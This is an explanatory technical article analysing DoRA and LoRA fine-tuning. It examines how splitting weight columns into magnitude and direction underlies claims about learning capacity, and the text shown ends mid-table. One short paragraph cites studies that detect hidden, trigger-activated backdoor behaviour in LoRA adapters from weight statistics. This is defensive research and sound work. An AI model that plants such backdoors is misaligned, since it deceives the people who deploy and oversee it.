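# Magnitude and direction in DoRA: how far claims about weight changes depend on the decomposition

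## What are LoRA and DoRA, and how is a weight matrix split into magnitude and direction?

DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) is a method for fine-tuning large neural networks, which means training them further on new data after their initial training (pretraining) on general data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DoRA* as a variant of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the leading method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources. DoRA splits each column of a weight matrix into its length (the magnitude) and the way it points (the direction). Liu and colleagues also used this split to compare how different fine-tuning methods change a network, and they took the comparison as evidence about how well each method can learn. Whether the comparison supports that conclusion depends first on how magnitude and direction are defined and calculated.

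### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Neural networks consist largely of linear layers. A linear layer takes a list x of k numbers, multiplies it by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, and puts out a list y of d numbers:

y = Wx

The entries of W are the weights, which training adjusts to reduce the network's errors. Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the pretrained network, so each new task needs its own copy of the whole model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, for which each fully fine-tuned copy takes up 350 gigabytes.

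LoRA leaves the pretrained matrix W0 alone and trains only an added term:

W = W0 + (alpha/r) BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3. The constant alpha scales the product BA. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, tuning alpha has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate (the size of the training steps), so Hu and colleagues set alpha once and did not tune it. In the formulas that follow, BA includes this scaling factor.

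Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the first step begins from exactly the pretrained network. After training, one can add BA to W0 and store the sum as a single matrix, so the fine-tuned network runs as fast as the original.

A 768 by 768 matrix, a common size in small language models, has 589,824 entries, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. LoRA at rank 8 trains 768 × 8 = 6,144 numbers in B and as many in A, for a total of 12,288, or one forty-eighth of the full count. At rank 384, it would train as many numbers as full fine-tuning. The low rank also limits how the columns can change. Column n of BA is B multiplied by column n of A, so at rank 8 the change to each of the 768 columns is a linear combination of the eight columns of B.

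Researchers disagree about how much accuracy LoRA loses compared with full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues started from the observation that LoRA is often less accurate. Thinking Machines, an AI company, later tuned the learning rate separately for each method and reported in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter (the pair B and A) could hold. In some settings, large batches (many training examples per step) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. Even on small datasets, LoRA did worse with adapters only on the attention matrices, which pass information between words, than with adapters on all the matrices. Earlier work had mostly attributed the gap to LoRA's small number of trainable parameters. Liu and colleagues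 looked for another cause in how each method changes the columns of the weight matrix.

### The length and direction of a column

In y = Wx, the layer multiplies each column of W by the corresponding input number and adds up the results. Column n therefore lists how strongly input n contributes to each output.

The length of a column is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the column by its length gives a unit column, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. Multiplying the two together gives the column back, so the split loses nothing. For a whole matrix, Liu and colleagues write

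W = m V/||V||

where ||V|| takes the length of each column separately, m is a list of k lengths, and V is any matrix whose columns point the right way. The simplest choice is V = W, with m equal to the column lengths of W.

Let W0 be a 2 by 2 matrix with first column (3, 4) and second column (0, 2). The first column has length 5, since 9 + 16 = 25, and its unit column is (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 2 and unit column (0, 1). Two possible updates change only the first column. One adds (0.6, 0.8) to it, and the other adds (1, −1).

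| | First column | Length | Unit column | Cosine with the pretrained column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| After adding (0.6, 0.8) | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| After adding (1, −1) | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

The cosine measures how nearly two columns point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first update only lengthens the column, so the first input affects both outputs a fifth more strongly. The second update only turns the column, by about 16 degrees, so the first input keeps the same total strength, but more of it goes to the first output and less to the second.

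Most updates change both length and direction. Even rank-1 LoRA can change only the length or only the direction of a single column, because an update confined to one column has rank 1. Making such a change in all columns at once can require a higher rank. For example, lengthening both columns of W0 by a fifth without changing their direction means adding 0.2 × W0, which rank-1 LoRA cannot do because that matrix has rank 2.

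### From weight normalization to DoRA

The split is older than LoRA. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, proposed it as a way to speed up the training of neural networks. They took the weights w that feed a single neuron and wrote them as

w = g v/||v||

with a number g for the length and a vector v for the direction. Training then adjusts g and v in place of w. Every w that existed before still exists, so the network can compute exactly the same functions. What changes is the parametrization, the choice of numbers that describe the weights, and with it the route that training takes, because a small step in g and v is not the same as a small step in w.

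In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images to classify, weight normalization made training markedly faster. The final test error was 8.46%, almost the same as the 8.43% for the ordinary parametrization. On Atari games, where training is noisier, the network with weight normalization reached higher best scores in three games out of four. A new parametrization can thus affect both how fast training goes and where it ends up, without adding to what the network can represent.

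DoRA carries the idea over to fine-tuning:

W = m (W0 + BA)/||W0 + BA||

The norm again applies to each column separately. W0 stays frozen while training adjusts the lengths in m and the LoRA factors B and A, which now change the direction. At the start, m holds the column lengths of W0 and B is zero, so the formula returns W0 exactly. Liu and colleagues see the fact that DoRA takes its starting values from pretraining as the main distinction from weight normalization. Salimans and Kingma trained from scratch, drawing v at random and setting g from a first batch of data, and Liu and colleagues regard such a method as sensitive to its starting values. A second difference, at least as important for the comparison with LoRA, is that v can move freely in weight normalization, whereas in DoRA the matrix that sets the directions can change only by a low-rank product.

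In the 2 by 2 example, m sets the length of the first column, (3, 4), and BA can change only its direction. Suppose BA adds (0.6, 0.8) while m stays at 5. The sum is (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6. Dividing by 6 and multiplying by 5 gives (3, 4) again, so the normalization cancels the update. To lengthen the column to 6, training has to raise m from 5 to 6. If BA adds (1, −1) instead, the column becomes (4, 3), just as it would under LoRA, because the sum already has length 5.

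DoRA trains only slightly more parameters than LoRA. It adds one per column, so the 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8 goes from 12,288 trainable parameters to 13,056. For the language model LLaMA-7B, Liu and colleagues report that the trainable parameters rise from 0.83% of the model's weights with LoRA to 0.84% with DoRA.

Those few extra numbers let DoRA reach more matrices than LoRA can. The formula divides each column of W0 + BA by a single number and multiplies it by an entry of m, which can take any value, so DoRA can rescale each column freely. It can match any LoRA result by setting m to the column lengths of W0 + BA. It can also lengthen every column by a fifth while leaving B at zero, which is the change that rank-1 LoRA could not make. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a mathematical classification of these methods, shows more generally that DoRA adds one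 free scaling factor per magnitude to what LoRA can reach, and that its total change to W0 can exceed LoRA's limit on rank. Any other difference between the two methods must come from the course of training. Describing DoRA as LoRA with free column rescaling is more modest than describing it as "learning magnitude and direction separately", though the two descriptions are compatible.

After training, one can compute the formula once and store the result as a single matrix, as with LoRA. This step, called merging, removes the extra time and memory that DoRA otherwise needs. According to Hugging Face's *Weight-Decomposed Low-Rank Adaptation (DoRA)*, the documentation of a widely used software library, an unmerged DoRA adapter on the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 takes 139% more time than a LoRA adapter. Storing intermediate results reduces the difference to 17% but uses 41% more memory.

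In the notation of Liu and colleagues, as in the example above, each column belongs to one input of the layer, so column norms give one magnitude per input. The published code on the method's project page, *DoRA* (2024), instead takes norms along the rows of a matrix whose rows belong to outputs, which gives one magnitude per output. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* attributes the mismatch to a transposed convention in the paper. Bakshi (2025), in *DoRA’s Magnitude Vector*, found the same difference between two implementations. Hugging Face's library gave 192 magnitudes for a layer with 576 inputs and 192 outputs, while a well-known tutorial gave 784 for a layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs. For a square matrix, both conventions give the same number of magnitudes, so the count doesn't show which one is in use.

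The per-output version is the one that matches weight normalization, where w holds all the weights that feed one neuron. It gives a different split from the per-column version. In the example, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the first column lengthens that column without changing its direction, but it changes the second row from (4, 2) to (4.8, 2), which points in a different direction.

### Two uses of the split

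In DoRA the split is a way to train. The lengths are parameters in their own right, and training moves them directly.

The same split can also be used to measure how fine-tuning changed a matrix. Comparing the column lengths and unit columns of the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices shows how far the lengths have changed and how far the columns have turned. This works for full fine-tuning, merged LoRA and merged DoRA. Liu and colleagues made these measurements before they developed DoRA. They reported that larger changes in length tend to accompany larger changes in direction under LoRA but smaller ones under full fine-tuning, and they designed DoRA to behave more like full fine-tuning.

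The two uses are easy to confuse because DoRA involves both. In a merged DoRA matrix, the length of each column is the trained value in m, provided that the measurement and the training take lengths along the same axis. A measured change in magnitude is then a change in one parameter that training could adjust on its own. LoRA and full fine-tuning have no such parameter. Their column lengths result from changes to other parameters and are computed afterwards.

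Other researchers have since used the measurement without the training method. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) applied it to the factors A and B separately, before and after fine-tuning on a summarization task, and found that A changed mainly in magnitude while B accounted for most of the change in direction. However, as Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T*, infinitely many pairs of factors give the same product. Doubling A and halving B changes the lengths in both but leaves BA, and therefore the network, unchanged. More general changes to the two factors can also alter their directions while preserving BA. The lengths and directions in A and B therefore depend partly on which pair of factors training happened to produce. The merged matrix W0 + BA, which Liu and colleagues measured, does not have this ambiguity.

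This matters in practice to people who use adapter weights as evidence. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used simple statistics of the size of BA to perfectly separate adapters with a hidden, trigger-activated behaviour from clean ones. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports equally clean separation using the geometry and spectrum of the updates. Anyone who draws conclusions from sizes and angles needs to know how much of a measurement reflects what the model learned, and how much comes from the training settings or the choice of what to measure.

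## What did the DoRA authors measure, and what did they find?

Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods by reducing the change in each weight matrix to two averages, one for length and one for direction, and plotting one against the other. They based their claim about learning capacity on whether the slope was positive or negative.

### Delta M and Delta D

Write m_n(0) for the length of column n in the pretrained matrix, and m_n(t) for its length after t training steps. For a matrix with k columns, the average change in length is

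Delta M = (|m_1(t) − m_1(0)| + ... + |m_k(t) − m_k(0)|) / k

The measure of direction uses c_n(t), the cosine between column n after t steps and the same column before fine-tuning:

Delta D = ((1 − c_1(t)) + ... + (1 − c_k(t))) / k

A column adds 0 to the sum in Delta D if it keeps its direction, 1 if it turns 90 degrees, and 2 if it reverses direction.

In the earlier 2 by 2 matrix with columns (3, 4) and (0, 2), adding (0.6, 0.8) to the first column lengthens it by 1 without changing its direction. The second column stays the same, so averaging over the two columns gives a Delta M of 0.5 and a Delta D of 0. Adding (1, −1) to the first column instead keeps its length at 5 but lowers the cosine between its old and new directions to 0.96, so Delta M is 0 and Delta D is 0.02.

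Delta M has the same units as the weights, while Delta D has no units, so comparing the two numbers can't tell us whether a matrix changed more in magnitude than in direction. We can only examine how they vary together.

Both averages also lose information. Delta M uses absolute values, so it is the same whether every column grows by 1 or half grow by 1 and the other half shrink by 1. Neither average shows which columns changed. If half the columns of a matrix only lengthen and the other half only turn, Delta M and Delta D can both be large, just as they can when every column does both. A trend in these averages across matrices therefore need not hold for individual columns.

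### The experiment on VL-BART

Liu and colleagues measured weight changes in VL-BART, a model that answers questions about images and describes them, built by joining an image encoder to a small language model, BART-base. The fine-tuning data came from four image-text tasks: two sets of questions about pictures (VQAv2 and GQA), a test of visual reasoning (NLVR2) and a captioning task (MSCOCO). The set-up followed a 2022 paper by Sung, Cho and Bansal, who applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Query matrices help determine which other positions in the input each position draws on, and value matrices determine what it receives from them.

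For each method, Liu and colleagues saved four checkpoints, three during training and one at the end. They merged the LoRA and DoRA adapters into the weights and computed Delta M and Delta D for each matrix against its pretrained version. Each point in their plots represents one layer at one checkpoint, and the plots cover six layers, so there are 24 points per method. BART-base has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and the paper does not specify which six the plots show.

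For the query matrices, the correlation between Delta D and Delta M was −0.62 under full fine-tuning, −0.31 under DoRA and +0.83 under LoRA. Matrices whose columns turned more therefore tended to change more in length under LoRA, but less under full fine-tuning and DoRA. Liu and colleagues show the same plots for the value matrices in an appendix and describe the patterns as similar, but they give no correlations for these matrices.

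In the conference version's query plots, Liu and colleagues gave each method its own horizontal scale for Delta D, and the ranges of the three scales barely overlap. The paper does not discuss this result. The last column of the table below converts the ranges into angles, assuming that every column in a matrix turned by the same angle.

| Method | Correlation, query matrices | Approximate range of the Delta D axis | Equivalent turn |
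|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.62 | 0.014 to 0.022 | 10 to 12 degrees |
| LoRA | +0.83 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 26 to 33 degrees |
| DoRA | −0.31 | 0.16 to 0.32 | 33 to 47 degrees |

Judging by the middle of each axis, Delta D, which measures how far the columns turned, was about seven times as large for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, and about thirteen times as large for DoRA. DoRA's trend has the same sign as full fine-tuning's, but the sizes of the turns alone would hardly suggest that DoRA behaves more like full fine-tuning than LoRA does. The learning rates of the runs may explain part of the difference in size.

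Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in Delta M that a straight line accounts for. That share is 69% for LoRA, 38% for full fine-tuning and about 10% for DoRA.

### How Liu and colleagues interpreted the trend

Liu and colleagues took LoRA's upward slope as a sign of a limitation. In their view, LoRA tends to increase or decrease the changes in magnitude and direction together, and it lacks the capacity for finer adjustments, such as a large change in one with only a slight change in the other. They considered such adjustments more characteristic of full fine-tuning. They suspected that LoRA has this limitation because it must learn magnitude and direction at the same time, which may be too complex for a low-rank update.

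They also suggested that full fine-tuning has a downward slope because a pretrained model already has much of the knowledge that a new task requires, so a method with enough capacity can make a large change in either length or direction without requiring both. DoRA's slope was negative too, and Liu and colleagues concluded that this pattern "signifies its superior learning capacity over LoRA". In addition to the plots, they gave an argument from gradients for why DoRA should slope downwards.

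In the plots, large changes in magnitude seemed to go with small changes in direction, so Liu and colleagues also tried training only the magnitudes in some matrices of LLaMA-7B, and both magnitude and direction in the rest. This reduced the trainable parameters from 0.84% of the model's weights to 0.39%.

The interpretation goes well beyond the measurement. The correlation describes 24 points from one set of training conditions. Establishing that LoRA cannot make some kind of change would require giving it a task that calls for that change and showing that it fails, which Liu and colleagues did not do. LoRA may have changed lengths and directions together because it cannot change them separately, or because of the training settings, and the plot would look the same in either case.

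The word "proportional", which Liu and colleagues use for LoRA's pattern, is also too strong. If Delta M were proportional to Delta D, doubling one would double the other, and the line through the points would pass through the origin. A correlation of +0.83 shows only that the points lie roughly along a rising line, which could start well above the origin and have a shallow slope.

It is also unclear why a negative trend should indicate capacity. A method that could set lengths and directions quite freely would produce whatever combination suited the task, and across layers this might give a positive trend, a negative one or none. The explanation from pretrained knowledge would account for the link if it were correct, but Liu and colleagues proposed it to explain a slope they had already seen, and nothing else in the experiment tests it.

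### What the paper leaves out

Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds, no uncertainty intervals for the correlations and no sweep over learning rates. They do not say at which training steps they saved the three intermediate checkpoints. Their appendix gives the settings for DoRA on VL-BART, including a rank of 128, an alpha of 128 and 20 passes through the data, but not those for the full fine-tuning and LoRA runs in the plots. These runs may have used the settings of Sung, Cho and Bansal, whose accuracy figures for both methods Liu and colleagues reused, but the paper does not confirm this.

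The missing intervals matter most for DoRA. If the 24 points were independent, the usual 95% interval for its correlation of −0.31 would run from about −0.63 to +0.11, which includes zero. The interval would be about −0.82 to −0.29 for full fine-tuning and +0.64 to +0.92 for LoRA. The points are not independent, because each layer supplies four of them from the same training run, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is big enough to remain clear even if the intervals are a good deal wider, but the evidence that DoRA has a negative trend at all is much weaker.

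In the accuracy comparison, LoRA trained 5.93% of the model's weights and DoRA 5.96%, which is consistent with rank 128 for both. For a 768 by 768 matrix, the size of BART-base's query matrices, LoRA at rank 128 trains 196,608 numbers, a third of the full count. If the LoRA run in the plots also used rank 128, its upward slope came from an adapter with fairly high capacity, and the experiment doesn't show how the slope would change at rank 8 or at full rank. Testing a series of ranks would have been the natural way to find out whether the low rank causes the pattern.

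The paper is also slightly inconsistent about which matrices the adapters changed. The main text names the query and value matrices, but the table of DoRA settings lists "Q,K", meaning query and key. The table is probably wrong, because adapters on only the query and key matrices would have left the value matrices unchanged from pretraining. Delta M and Delta D would then both be zero for the value matrices, and there would have been nothing to plot for them in the appendix.

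### A repetition on GPT-2

Qin, Zhang and Xie (2024) repeated the analysis on another model in *BiDoRA*. Their method, also called BiDoRA, keeps DoRA's formula but trains the magnitudes and directions on different data. It alternates between training the directions on 80% of the training examples and the magnitudes on the remaining 20%, then trains the directions once more on all the examples. Qin and colleagues argued that DoRA still ties the magnitudes and directions together by training them at the same time, and that separating them would bring the pattern closer to that of full fine-tuning.

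They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million weights, on the E2E dataset. It contains about 42,000 training examples, in which the model has to turn a list of facts about a restaurant into ordinary sentences. The adapters had rank 4, far below the 128 of the VL-BART experiment. Qin and colleagues reported the following "correlation values", with only the sign given here for two of the methods on the query matrices:

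| Method | Query matrices | Value matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | negative | −49.279 |
| LoRA | positive | +2.503 |
| DoRA | −1.784 | −5.485 |
| BiDoRA | −8.042 | −10.547 |

The six numbers in the table are most likely the slopes of regression lines, the straight lines that best fit the points. Qin and colleagues label them k, a common symbol for a slope, and Liu and colleagues had drawn regression lines through plots of the same kind. The numbers cannot be correlations, because a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities vary together, always lies between −1 and 1, and all six fall outside that range.

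The two quantities are related as follows:

slope = correlation × (spread of Delta M / spread of Delta D)

where the spread is the standard deviation. Three points are enough to show the difference. Let Delta D be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and consider three possible sets of values for Delta M:

| Delta M at the three points | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | −10 | −1 |
| 30, 20, 10 | −100 | −1 |
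| 3, 0, 1 | −10 | −0.65 |

Multiplying every Delta M by ten makes the slope ten times as steep, but the points fit a line just as well as before. Writing the same weights in smaller units would do the same. Lowering the middle point from 2 to 0 weakens the correlation but leaves the slope at −10. A steep slope is therefore not evidence of a strong relationship, and relationships of quite different strength can have the same slope.

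This undermines how Qin and colleagues used their numbers. They took BiDoRA's −8.042 to be closer to full fine-tuning than DoRA's −1.784 and counted this in favour of BiDoRA's learning capacity. In an appendix, they stated the general rule that a more strongly negative correlation indicates a larger capacity. The rule has no basis for slopes, because a slope changes with the units. It also fails for true correlations. If the complaint against LoRA is that it ties the change in length to the change in direction, a correlation of −1 cannot be the ideal, because the change in direction would then determine the change in length exactly, as it would at +1.

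The slope that Qin and colleagues measured for full fine-tuning may be steep mainly because full fine-tuning turned the columns less. A correlation cannot go beyond −1, so a slope of −49.279 means that the spread of Delta M was at least 49 times the spread of Delta D. That happens easily when the columns hardly turn. In the VL-BART plots, the Delta D axis covered a range of only 0.008 for full fine-tuning, against 0.16 for DoRA. With the same correlation and the same spread in Delta M, a Delta D range one twentieth as wide makes the slope twenty times as steep.

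None of this changes the signs, because a slope and a correlation always have the same sign. On GPT-2, a second model, with text-only data and a much lower rank, the slope was again positive for LoRA and negative for full fine-tuning and DoRA, in both the query and value matrices. This supports the original observation and makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to VL-BART. The strength of the relationships on GPT-2 remains unknown, because it can't be determined from the slopes alone. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why their training scheme should separate magnitude from direction.

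### Other measurements since

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) came close to another replication in *BoRA*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 80 passes through the data. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, DoRA and their own method, BoRA, which has trainable magnitudes for rows as well as columns. For the query matrices, they tracked Delta M and Delta D from one step to the next and from the start of training to the end.

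By the end, DoRA had changed the column lengths much more than LoRA had, though the two had changed direction by comparable amounts. This difference in length appeared only along the columns, where DoRA has its trainable magnitudes. DoRA's row lengths changed about as little as LoRA's. This fits the idea that DoRA's magnitudes change more because training can adjust them directly.

However, Wang and colleagues averaged their results over all 12 layers, which removes the comparison between layers that Liu and colleagues' finding depends on. They also computed no correlation. They deliberately chose a small model, remarking that the pattern is hard to represent for large language models, which have so few trainable magnitudes compared with weights.

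Two papers on federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data, applied the measures to the LoRA factors A and B. *FeDeRA* (2024) measured how the factors changed from one round of training to the next, and found changes several to hundreds of times larger with ordinary LoRA than with its own way of choosing the starting values. *FedLoRA-Optimizer* (2025) compared the factors for individual tasks with those for all tasks together, using LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The directions varied about 1.7 times as much in A as in B, and the magnitudes about 41 times as much in B as in A.

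This is roughly the reverse of the earlier result on a summarization task, where A changed mainly in magnitude and B in direction. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because one compared the factors before and after training and the other compared them between tasks. Still, they give little reason to expect that one factor will consistently change in magnitude and the other in direction. Neither federated paper compared full fine-tuning with merged LoRA weights, so neither tests the original contrast.

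The evidence on how Delta M and Delta D correlate in full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from BART-base and GPT-2 medium, both small and old by current standards. No published study appears to have repeated the measurement on a recent large language model.

### How the claim grew stronger

Later descriptions of the finding tend to leave out its hedges. Liu and colleagues wrote that the difference between the methods "likely" mirrors their capacity to learn. *Spectral Adapter* (2024) stays close to the original, attributing to them the view that LoRA cannot combine a small change in direction with a large change in magnitude. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient fine-tuning, describes the two changes as "directly proportional" under LoRA and inversely related under full fine-tuning. NVIDIA's *Introducing DoRA, a High-Performing Alternative to LoRA for Fine-Tuning*, a blog post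 from the company where most of the DoRA authors worked, contrasts a "negative slope" for DoRA and full fine-tuning with a "positive correlation" for LoRA, as if slope and correlation were the same. Qin and colleagues went further and credited Liu and colleagues with having shown theoretically that coupling reduces LoRA's capacity, although Liu and colleagues had based that claim on their interpretation of a plot.

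By 2026, papers were treating the observation as a general fact about LoRA. *CrossVLA* (2026), on models that control robots, says one reason to use DoRA is that LoRA disturbs magnitude and direction at the same time. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) hypothesizes that this coupling explains why DoRA did slightly better than LoRA on mathematics problems. *Chronicals* (2026), which describes a software framework for fine-tuning, suggests that LoRA sometimes falls behind full fine-tuning because of an "inability to independently adjust weight magnitudes".

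*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a different claim, that full fine-tuning changes direction more than magnitude, while LoRA conflates the two. Liu and colleagues reported how changes in magnitude and direction vary together across layers. They did not report that one was larger, and their measurements could not have shown it, because Delta M is in units of weight and Delta D has no units.

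The claim that LoRA "couples" magnitude and direction can mean two things. It may mean that LoRA has no separate parameter for a column's length, but full fine-tuning has none either, so this cannot explain why the two methods' slopes have opposite signs. Or it may mean that LoRA cannot change a column's length without turning the column, which is false. A rank-1 update can lengthen a single column without turning it, and a rank-128 update can do the same to any 128 of the 768 columns of a query matrix, each by a different amount. If the columns of W0 are linearly independent, a rank-128 update cannot lengthen more than 128 of them while leaving every column's direction unchanged.

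## How much of the pattern follows from geometry and from pooling?

An update to a column can change both its length and its direction, so Delta M and Delta D may rise or fall together for reasons unrelated to what a method can learn. Some of these reasons are geometric, and others arise because Liu and colleagues took absolute values and pooled all layers and checkpoints into one correlation. The calculations below are original, except where a named source supplies the figures or the argument.

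### How one update changes length and direction

Take a pretrained column of length L. Any update to it has a parallel part, which lies along the column, and a perpendicular part, at right angles to it. Let p be the size of the parallel part, negative if it points backwards, and q the size of the perpendicular part. The updated column is then the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are L + p and q. By Pythagoras' theorem,

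new length = √((L + p)² + q²)

and the cosine c between the old and new columns is (L + p) divided by the new length. Combining the two formulas gives an exact result:

change in length = p + (1 − c) × new length

The quantity 1 − c is what the column contributes to Delta D, so the change in direction is itself one of the terms in the change in length. For small updates, the two measures are approximately

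change in length ≈ p + q²/(2L)

1 − c ≈ q²/(2L²)

The parallel part changes the length directly and has almost no effect on the direction. The perpendicular part turns the column but also lengthens it, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides. Both effects of q grow roughly with its square.

In the earlier example, adding (1, −1) to the column (3, 4) turned it by 16 degrees and left its length at 5 because the two terms cancelled. The update has a parallel part, with p = −0.2, as well as a perpendicular part, with q = 1.4, although the unchanged length makes it look purely perpendicular. The perpendicular part lengthened the column by about 0.2 and the backward parallel part shortened it by the same amount, so an update needs both parts to turn a column without lengthening it.

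### The trend that random updates would give

If p is small enough to ignore, the change in length is about L(1 − c). For a set of matrices whose columns all have length L, this means

Delta M ≈ L × Delta D

which is a rising straight line through the origin with slope L. No learning is necessary to produce it. Adding noise at right angles to the columns would do, provided that the amount of noise varied between matrices or checkpoints.

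Salimans and Kingma described this lengthening earlier for weight normalization, where each plain gradient step is perpendicular to the vector v and multiplies its length by √(1 + c²), where c is the size of the step relative to v. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) proves a more general version for scale-invariant weights, meaning weights whose length has no effect on the network's output. As *AdamP* (2020) explains, the gradient for such weights is always perpendicular to them, so under plain gradient descent they can only grow. The query matrices that Liu and colleagues measured are not scale-invariant, since doubling one changes how the model distributes its attention, so their updates can have a part parallel to the weights.

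Even if each step is perpendicular to the current column, the total update since pretraining may not be perpendicular to the pretrained column. A column that turns 10 degrees in a single perpendicular step grows by 1.5%, but if it turns the same 10 degrees in ten equal steps, all in the same plane, it grows by only 0.15%. Steps in random directions do not reduce the growth in this way, and on average they reproduce the line with slope L. Noisy training should therefore show more of the automatic lengthening than smooth training.

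A random update is a useful baseline because it has no relation to the task or to the pretrained column. If the column has length L and d entries, a random update of length q is nearly perpendicular to it. The small parallel part typically lengthens or shortens the column by about q/√d, while the perpendicular part lengthens it by about q²/(2L). The perpendicular part has the larger effect once q/L exceeds 2/√d, which is about 7% for a BART-base query column with 768 entries.

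The table gives the results for many columns of length 1 with 768 entries each.

| Size of update relative to column | Typical parallel part | Lengthening from perpendicular part | Share of columns that grow | Delta M | Delta D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±0.00036 | 0.00005 | 56% | 0.00029 | 0.00005 |
| 7.2% | ±0.0026 | 0.0026 | 84% | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 20% | ±0.0072 | 0.020 | 99.7% | 0.020 | 0.019 |

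At 1%, the parallel part is about seven times the lengthening from the perpendicular part, and almost as many columns shrink as grow. At 20%, nearly every column grows, and Delta M almost equals Delta D, as the formula predicts for columns of length 1.

For columns of equal length, random updates of different sizes give a positive trend both below and above the 7% point. Below it, Delta M grows roughly with the square root of Delta D, because larger random updates also have larger parallel parts and Delta M ignores their sign. Above it, the relationship approaches a straight line.

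### Where real updates fall

The VL-BART experiment was well above the 7% point. Judging by the ranges of Delta D in the plots, the perpendicular part was about 17% to 21% of the column length under full fine-tuning and 48% to 65% under LoRA. Random updates of that size should produce a rising line.

Liu and colleagues treated LoRA's positive trend as a sign of limited capacity, but updates with no particular relation to the pretrained columns would also give a positive trend. The negative trend under full fine-tuning departs from this baseline, so it is the result that needs explaining.

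The matching sign doesn't prove that geometry caused LoRA's trend. Comparing the slope with the column lengths would be a stronger test. For the value matrices of GPT-2 medium, Qin and colleagues reported +2.503 for LoRA, which is probably a slope. If the updates were nearly perpendicular and the layers had similar column lengths, the columns should be about 2.5 long, or about 0.08 for a typical entry in a column of 1,024. Qin and colleagues don't report the column lengths, but they would be easy to check because the GPT-2 weights are public.

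Figures from Hu and colleagues allow a partial check on a much larger model, GPT-3. The paper reports that the pretrained query matrix in layer 48 had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 61.95. LoRA updates to that matrix had norms of 6.91 at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64, or about 11% and 6% of the matrix's norm. Both are well above the crossover for random updates, which is 1.8% for GPT-3's columns of 12,288 entries.

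They also measured how much of the pretrained matrix lies in the directions that the update uses, and found a norm of 0.32 at rank 4. This limits the net parallel part of the update. If we multiply each pretrained column's length by the parallel part of its update and add the results, the total must be between −2.2 and 2.2, because its size can be no larger than 6.91 × 0.32. The sum of the squared column lengths changes by twice that total plus 6.91², so it must have risen by between 43 and 52 from 3,838, an increase of 1.1% to 1.4%.

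So a real LoRA update made the columns longer overall, although it had almost no net component along them. Individual columns may still have had sizeable parallel components that cancelled in the sum. At rank 64, the corresponding limits range from a slight decrease to a 0.7% increase, so the figures do not show whether that matrix grew.

Real updates are not random, however. Hu and colleagues obtained only 0.02 when they repeated the rank-4 measurement with random directions, so the real update overlapped with the pretrained matrix far more than expected by chance, though the overlap was still small. Salimans and Kingma found that the weight vector often lies close to the direction in which its gradient varies most. If that also holds during fine-tuning, parallel parts could be much larger than q/√d, and the crossover would come later. But they observed this for the weights feeding one neuron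 in networks trained from scratch, so it may not hold for the columns of a pretrained query matrix.

Some fine-tuning makes smaller updates than those in VL-BART. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning (training on rewards) after pretraining, found that no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the pretrained weights, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. A random update that small would have a parallel part larger than its automatic lengthening in any column with fewer than about 40,000 entries. The total weight change in that study was about seven times smaller with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, partly because LoRA did not update the embedding and output layers. But in VL-BART, the columns turned much further with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The size of an update, and therefore the trend expected from geometry, depends on the training run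 as well as the method.

### The gradient argument for DoRA

Liu and colleagues also argued mathematically that DoRA should have a negative slope. They compare two possible first updates to a column, equal in length. The one that turns the column less must lie closer to the line of the column. In DoRA, the gradient for the magnitude m is the length of the column's gradient multiplied by the cosine between that gradient and the column. They take the update to be proportional to the gradient, so the update that turns the column less goes with a larger gradient for m. They conclude that DoRA combines larger changes in magnitude with smaller changes in direction.

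The geometric argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the updates have equal length. If p² + q² is fixed, a larger parallel part means a smaller perpendicular one. The table shows three updates of length 0.1 to a column of length 1.

| Angle between update and column | Parallel part | Perpendicular part | Change in length | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
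| 45 degrees | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.0022 |
| 90 degrees | 0 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
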